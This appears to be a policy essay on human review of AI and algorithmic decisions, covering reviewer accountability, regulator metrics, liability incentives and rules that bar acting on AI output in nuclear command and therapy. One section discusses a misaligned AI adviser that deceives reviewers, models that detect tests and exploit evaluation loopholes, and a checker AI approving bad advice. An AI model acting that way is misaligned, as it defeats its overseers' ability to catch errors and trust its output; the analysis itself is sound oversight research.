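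Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a 2018 Arizona crash in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators faulted both her distraction and Uber's failure to make sure its drivers were paying attention.

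A reasonable test is whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to stop the error. The prosecutor in Payne's case could have looked up her citations in minutes, so it made sense to suspend her. A doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month averages about 2,700 per working day and can't read the files. Punishing that doctor would do little good if the company gave the same workload to someone else.

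### Evidence before adoption

Green wants agencies to justify, in two stages, using an algorithm for important decisions before they adopt it. He doesn't want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone.

First, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

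| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing the algorithm first with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use it, and monitoring those professionals after it goes live.

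In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval.

This would make senior officials answer for the system before it hurts anyone. It might have exposed Robodebt's unlawful income averaging. But the tests would be expensive for a small agency, and laboratory results don't always predict what people do at work. Delay also does harm if the algorithm is good. Other counties would go without a tool like Colorado's risk score while they waited for approval. The public might also approve a bad system or reject a useful one.

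### What review is for, besides catching errors

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having for other reasons. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain a circumstance that the form didn't ask about, hear the reasons for the decision, and talk to somebody with the power to change it. Green himself cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm.

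This argument supports requiring a conversation, but it gives little support to requiring only a signature. Rucker and colleagues describe a Maryland man who received a letter from a Cigna doctor refusing to pay for a $350 blood test. The letter said the test wasn't medically necessary. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors didn't see patient records in such cases. A letter like that leaves the patient with nobody to talk to, and may mislead him into thinking a doctor has considered his case.

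An agency could also hold the conversation after the decision, letting software approve straightforward applications and offering a meeting to everyone it intends to refuse. The offer would have to be automatic, because few people appeal. Green likewise objects to laws that only let people request human intervention, because those who need it most may not know about it and may already have been harmed.

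The law can hold an agency or company responsible for a decision whether or not an employee approved it. This weakens another argument for keeping a reviewer, that without one nobody is answerable. Holding the organization responsible also avoids the moral crumple zone. A reviewer who has to give reasons does create a record that a court can examine, but naming a reviewer adds accountability mainly when that person had a real choice.

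The EDPS thinks organisations can make weak review stronger. It adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. A legal power to override isn't enough. From 2014 to 2019, advisers at Poland's public employment services could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

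The EDPS also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust of reviewers into the system. Organisations would have to justify their use of automation, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions and give each body a narrow mandate. People could challenge decisions in court, and organisations would have to publish the results when they test their human oversight. Most of these ideas come from theories of democratic government, so their effect on the share of errors reviewers catch is unknown. Publishing test results would probably reduce errors the most, because it would expose reviews that don't work.

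### What could a regulator measure?

An inspector could ask for several figures, but organisations could manipulate all of them:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Leave files open on the screen |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree | Give reviewers a quota of overrides |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Reviewers who miss serious mistakes | Plant obvious errors, or warn reviewers that a test is coming |

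Review time is the easiest evidence to record. A very short review is strong evidence that the review was nominal, but a long one proves little, since slower workers in Beck's experiment were hardly more accurate. An average can also hide very short reviews. If reviewers spend one second on 90% of cases and five minutes on the rest, the average is about 31 seconds. A regulator should therefore ask for the full distribution of times, and for records of which documents reviewers opened.

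Override rates are harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. They may have deferred too much, or the system may usually have been right.

A regulator who knows the system's error rate can say more. With q, d and f again standing for the error rate, the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers override is

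o = qd + (1 − q)f

The catch rate therefore can't be higher than the override rate divided by the system's error rate. If reviewers override 5% of outputs and 20% of outputs are wrong, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, at least three in every five overrides are mistakes. To estimate the error rate, the regulator could have experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output.

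The formula also shows why override quotas are dangerous. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose a regulator required reviewers to override 10% of outputs when only 2% were wrong. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have to override eight correct outputs in every 100 to comply.

Planting errors in the AI's outputs gives the most direct evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes, provided that the regulator chooses the errors and doesn't announce the test. The regulator should also count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, or an organisation could pass by telling staff to object to everything. The main difficulty is practical, because testing a benefits office this way would require the regulator to invent convincing applicants and make sure that nobody paid or accused them.

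### How liability changes the decision

Professionals also think about whether they could be sued. An American patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard. A doctor is therefore usually safe following an AI that recommends the standard treatment. If the AI recommends an unusual treatment, the doctor is safer ignoring the advice, even if that treatment would be better for the patient. This could change as AI becomes part of normal care, because a record that the doctor dismissed a correct warning would look bad in court. The EDPS warns that operators may already be reluctant to override a system in case it turns out to be right.

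A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it would hurt the patient equally. The doctor should then override the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But if the doctor expects k times as much blame for a wrongful override as for following bad advice, the safest course for the doctor is to override only when the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds

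k/(k + 1)

If a doctor would be blamed three times as much for wrongly overriding the AI as for following its bad advice, overriding carries less expected blame only when the doctor is more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold falls to 25%.

Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Fear of blame may also help explain this, because the public may blame a judge if a released defendant commits a crime but rarely finds out that a jailed one would have caused no trouble. Racial bias is another possible explanation, and Green cites evidence of it in judges' decisions.

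Liability works better where a reviewer can check whether the AI's output is correct. Courts fine lawyers for citing invented cases but not for leaving out real ones. This need not make lawyers too cautious, because a lawyer who doubts a case can look it up and keep it if it exists. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan often can't check, so a heavier penalty may only change which mistake the radiologist prefers to risk.

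Lawmakers can also put more of the liability on the companies that make the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation for defective software without proving that its maker was negligent. This gives the maker a stronger reason to prevent errors instead of relying on doctors to catch them. But if hospitals expected the maker to pay, they would have less reason to give doctors time to check the software's output.

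## When is it better not to act on AI output at all?

A law can give reviewers more time, better information and the power to say no, but none of that helps if they still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The argument for an abstention rule starts from that problem:

1. A wrong action would do severe harm that nobody could undo.
2. The reviewer can't verify the output before the decision is due.
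3. The error may not be an isolated slip. Many people may be relying on the same AI and getting the same wrong answer, or the system may be steering them towards it.
4. Review would therefore stop few of the errors that matter most.
5. A less dangerous alternative exists, such as waiting or relying on separate evidence.
6. It is therefore better not to act on the output.

People often leave out the premise about an alternative, but the argument fails without it, because doing nothing can be deadly too. Let B be the good done by acting on a correct output and H the harm done by acting on a wrong one, both compared with what would happen without the AI. If reviewers never override a correct output, then acting on what they approve does more harm than good when

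q(1 − d)H > (1 − q)B

Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Without review, not acting is better if a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the threshold rises to about 250 times. Review would make the AI worth using for many more decisions, but probably not for one that could start a nuclear war.

Shared errors make the worst case worse, even if the average number of errors stays the same. If 1,000 hospitals follow separate sources of advice that are each wrong 1% of the time, about ten will be wrong, and they can learn from the others' results. If all 1,000 use the same AI, there may be a 1% chance that they are all wrong at once.

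The argument doesn't apply where an easy, reliable check exists. A lawyer who can look up a cited case, for example, doesn't need to avoid AI research altogether.

### What existing rules forbid

Few rules ban AI from a whole field. Most reserve one step for a person:

| Rule | Forbidden | Still allowed | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy | Letting AI weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in early warning and communications | Hard to obtain, with no accidental launches to count |
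| Illinois therapy law | AI that treats clients, makes its own therapeutic decisions or detects emotions | Scheduling, billing, notes, and treatment plans that a professional approves | The law requires no evaluation |
| Peer review ban at ICML | Any use of an LLM by the reviewer | Review without an LLM | A randomised trial found almost no change in scores |

**Nuclear weapons.** The US policy comes from Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The section allows AI in early warning but keeps the final authorisation with people, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop it. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a stricter rule for the next defence act. The rule would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a senator's proposal to ban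 AI from nuclear targeting as well, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill was still before Congress in early December.

These rules stop a machine from making the decision, but a president could still act on its advice without verifying it. Suppose an AI reads satellite data and reports incoming missiles, and the president has a few minutes to respond. An order to launch would be a human action even if the president had no other evidence of an attack.

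A true abstention rule would forbid a launch unless a separate system confirmed the attack. The second system would need its own data, because experts fear that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch (Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Some official statements suggest a broader rule than a launch ban. Under President Biden, the US position was that a human should stay in the loop for "informing" nuclear decisions as well as executing them (Liang (2024), *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*), but that would still allow a person to pass on an AI's warning without checking it.

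The Senate committee's bill would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving military AI and autonomous weapons, which could eventually provide some evidence.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bans some uses of AI in therapy and allows others with human review. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a statement from IDFPR, the state's professional regulator. A therapist may not use AI to detect a client's emotions or let it conduct any part of the therapy, even under supervision. But AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, so a careless therapist could still approve a bad plan.

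AI may also write therapy notes, but if it uses a recorded or transcribed session, the client must agree in writing after learning what the AI is for. Clicking through general terms of use doesn't count as agreement. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Illinois law also bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public, since only a licensed professional may conduct therapy. However, the law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and it doesn't mention general-purpose chatbots. Someone who can't find a therapy app might describe their panic attacks to an ordinary chatbot, which may have fewer safeguards. Researchers could test whether the law helps by comparing Illinois with similar states before and after it took effect. They would need to count the people who went to a therapist instead of a chatbot and those who went without help.

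Other rules require a qualified person to make the decision but don't ban AI from the work leading up to it. England's Crown Prosecution Service does this for legal decisions, and California does it for insurance refusals. If the allegations against Cigna are true, such a decision can involve very little judgement. A ban on any AI use is clearer, but people may ignore it. More than a fifth of surveyed reviewers under ICML's ban admitted doing so.

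### If the adviser is misaligned

The errors in most of the experiments described so far were accidental or planted by researchers. AI safety researchers also worry about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend. Such a system might give harmful advice to further those goals. If it is more capable than the person checking it, it may be able to predict what that person will accept.

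Review that relies on reading the advice would offer little protection if harmful advice looked as good as the rest. Suppose 5% of an adviser's recommendations are harmful. If a reviewer stops 60% of these and approves all the good ones, about 2% of the approved recommendations are harmful. If the reviewer can't tell the harmful ones from the good ones, 5% of the approved recommendations are harmful, the same as without review.

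A high catch rate on accidental errors doesn't rule this out. Beck's workers, for example, caught most wrong digits but missed most breaches of the reporting rules. Their average catch rate would therefore poorly predict how well they would review a system that made only less obvious errors.

Some evidence supports parts of this argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. That makes good behaviour in testing less reassuring. LLMs have also out-argued elite human debaters in experiments, although the researchers had told them to persuade. None of this shows that the AI tools now used in hospitals or courts are trying to deceive their reviewers.

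A reviewer can sometimes check the work of a more capable AI. A clerk can check whether a court judgment cited by an AI exists, and a simple program can verify a proof that no human could have written. The argument for not acting on AI output is strongest when the only support for the advice is the AI's own reasoning, as with a strategy for a trade war.

A second AI might catch errors that a person can't. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that a fallible checker must itself be checked. Taken literally, that would also rule out human reviewers, who are fallible too. It matters more whether the checker is likely to miss the same errors as the first AI, and two AIs with similar training may well do so. If both are misaligned, the checker might even have a reason to approve bad advice.

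### What abstaining costs

**The AI may be better than the person.** If a doctor misdiagnoses 15% of patients and an AI misdiagnoses 5%, a hospital that refuses to use the AI gets 100 more diagnoses wrong for every 1,000 patients. Not using AI could do harm even in nuclear early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information, which might help officials recognise a false alarm.

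*Flow-by-Flow*'s point about rising volume is a good reply for patent offices and courts, where anyone can use AI to file more. It is much weaker for a hospital with a fixed number of patients, where a lower error rate means fewer errors, so *Flow-by-Flow* excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from its argument.

**Some people have no expert to ask.** The Illinois law is meant to give people qualified therapists, but a ban on AI therapy doesn't create any appointments. The ban helps people who would have used a bad chatbot and now see a therapist, but it hurts those who would have used a helpful one and now get nothing. An abstention rule is easier to justify if the government also pays for the alternative.

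**Rivals may still act on AI output.** In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. All the nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

Those votes don't mean that the nuclear powers want machines to launch weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) itself notes that the United States and China affirmed human control over the launch decision in 2024, and that Britain and France have a similar policy. But such promises are hard to check, since no country is likely to let a rival inspect its command software. In September 2026 two American lawmakers asked President Trump to seek a commitment to human control from China's leader, Xi Jinping,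 according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026).

A country might also see an advantage in giving AI more control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, possibly because a threat to retaliate is more believable if nobody can back out. But then nobody can stop a launch after a false alarm. A country whose weapons would survive a first strike has less to gain from automation, because it can confirm an attack and still respond. The case for automation is stronger where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence.

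**People may not know that AI shaped a decision.** The English prosecutor who cited an invented case may have been in this position. An analyst may draft a report with AI, and a general who reads it may pass its warning on to the president. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without the frameworks needed to manage it. A rule against acting on AI output is hard to follow unless each report records where its information came from.

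AI can also influence people by raising no alarm. If a warning system misses an incoming attack, officials will probably do nothing, and a rule against launching on its advice won't help them. They would need another source that could reveal the attack.

### Between acting and abstaining

Someone who doubts an AI's advice can often do something less drastic than ignoring it.

Waiting to act on an AI's output helps if new evidence is likely to arrive, or if the person needs time to think without the AI's arguments in front of them. Otherwise, it only postpones the same decision. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of discovering an error, multiplied by the harm avoided, exceeds the harm caused by waiting. A surgeon can usually wait a day for a biopsy result before removing an organ, but not if the patient is bleeding to death.

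Waiting can also keep reviewers from being overwhelmed. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Hiring may not keep up with such growth. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping the work admitted for review, based on countable features such as pages and claims, and making submissions above the cap wait. Honest applicants would have to wait too, but in simulations with assumed growth rates, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years more than extra review capacity alone.

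**Getting a second, independent source** can help greatly when the danger is rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Then only about 1% of its alarms are real. If an equally good second system also reports an attack, and its false alarms are independent, the probability of a real attack rises to about 99%. But if the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same satellite data, the probability is only about 2%.

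A small trial can limit the harm from a bad AI output. For example, a benefits agency could test an AI's proposed eligibility rule on 100 applicants before applying it to 10,000. If the rule wrongly refused 5% of people, the agency would harm about five people instead of 500, and could correct those five decisions. The trial would have a 99% chance of including at least one wrongful refusal, though the agency would still have to recognise the mistake. If the rule wrongly refused only one person in 1,000, that chance would fall to about 10%. Small trials therefore expose common failures more reliably than rare ones. They are also less reassuring if an AI can behave differently when it detects a test, and some actions, such as a nuclear launch, can't be tried on a small, reversible scale.

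**An AI can suggest options and leave the choice to a person.** A therapist could ask an AI for possible causes of a client's insomnia, then question the client about each. The therapist still gets some of the AI's knowledge and has a reason to look for evidence. This works less well if the therapist can't judge the suggestions or the AI leaves out the right one. Writing a list before looking at the AI's would help with omissions, but only if the therapist could have thought of the missing cause.

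An AI that is meant only to suggest options can also easily end up making the choice. When it lists five, it usually has to put one first, and a busy person may not read the rest.
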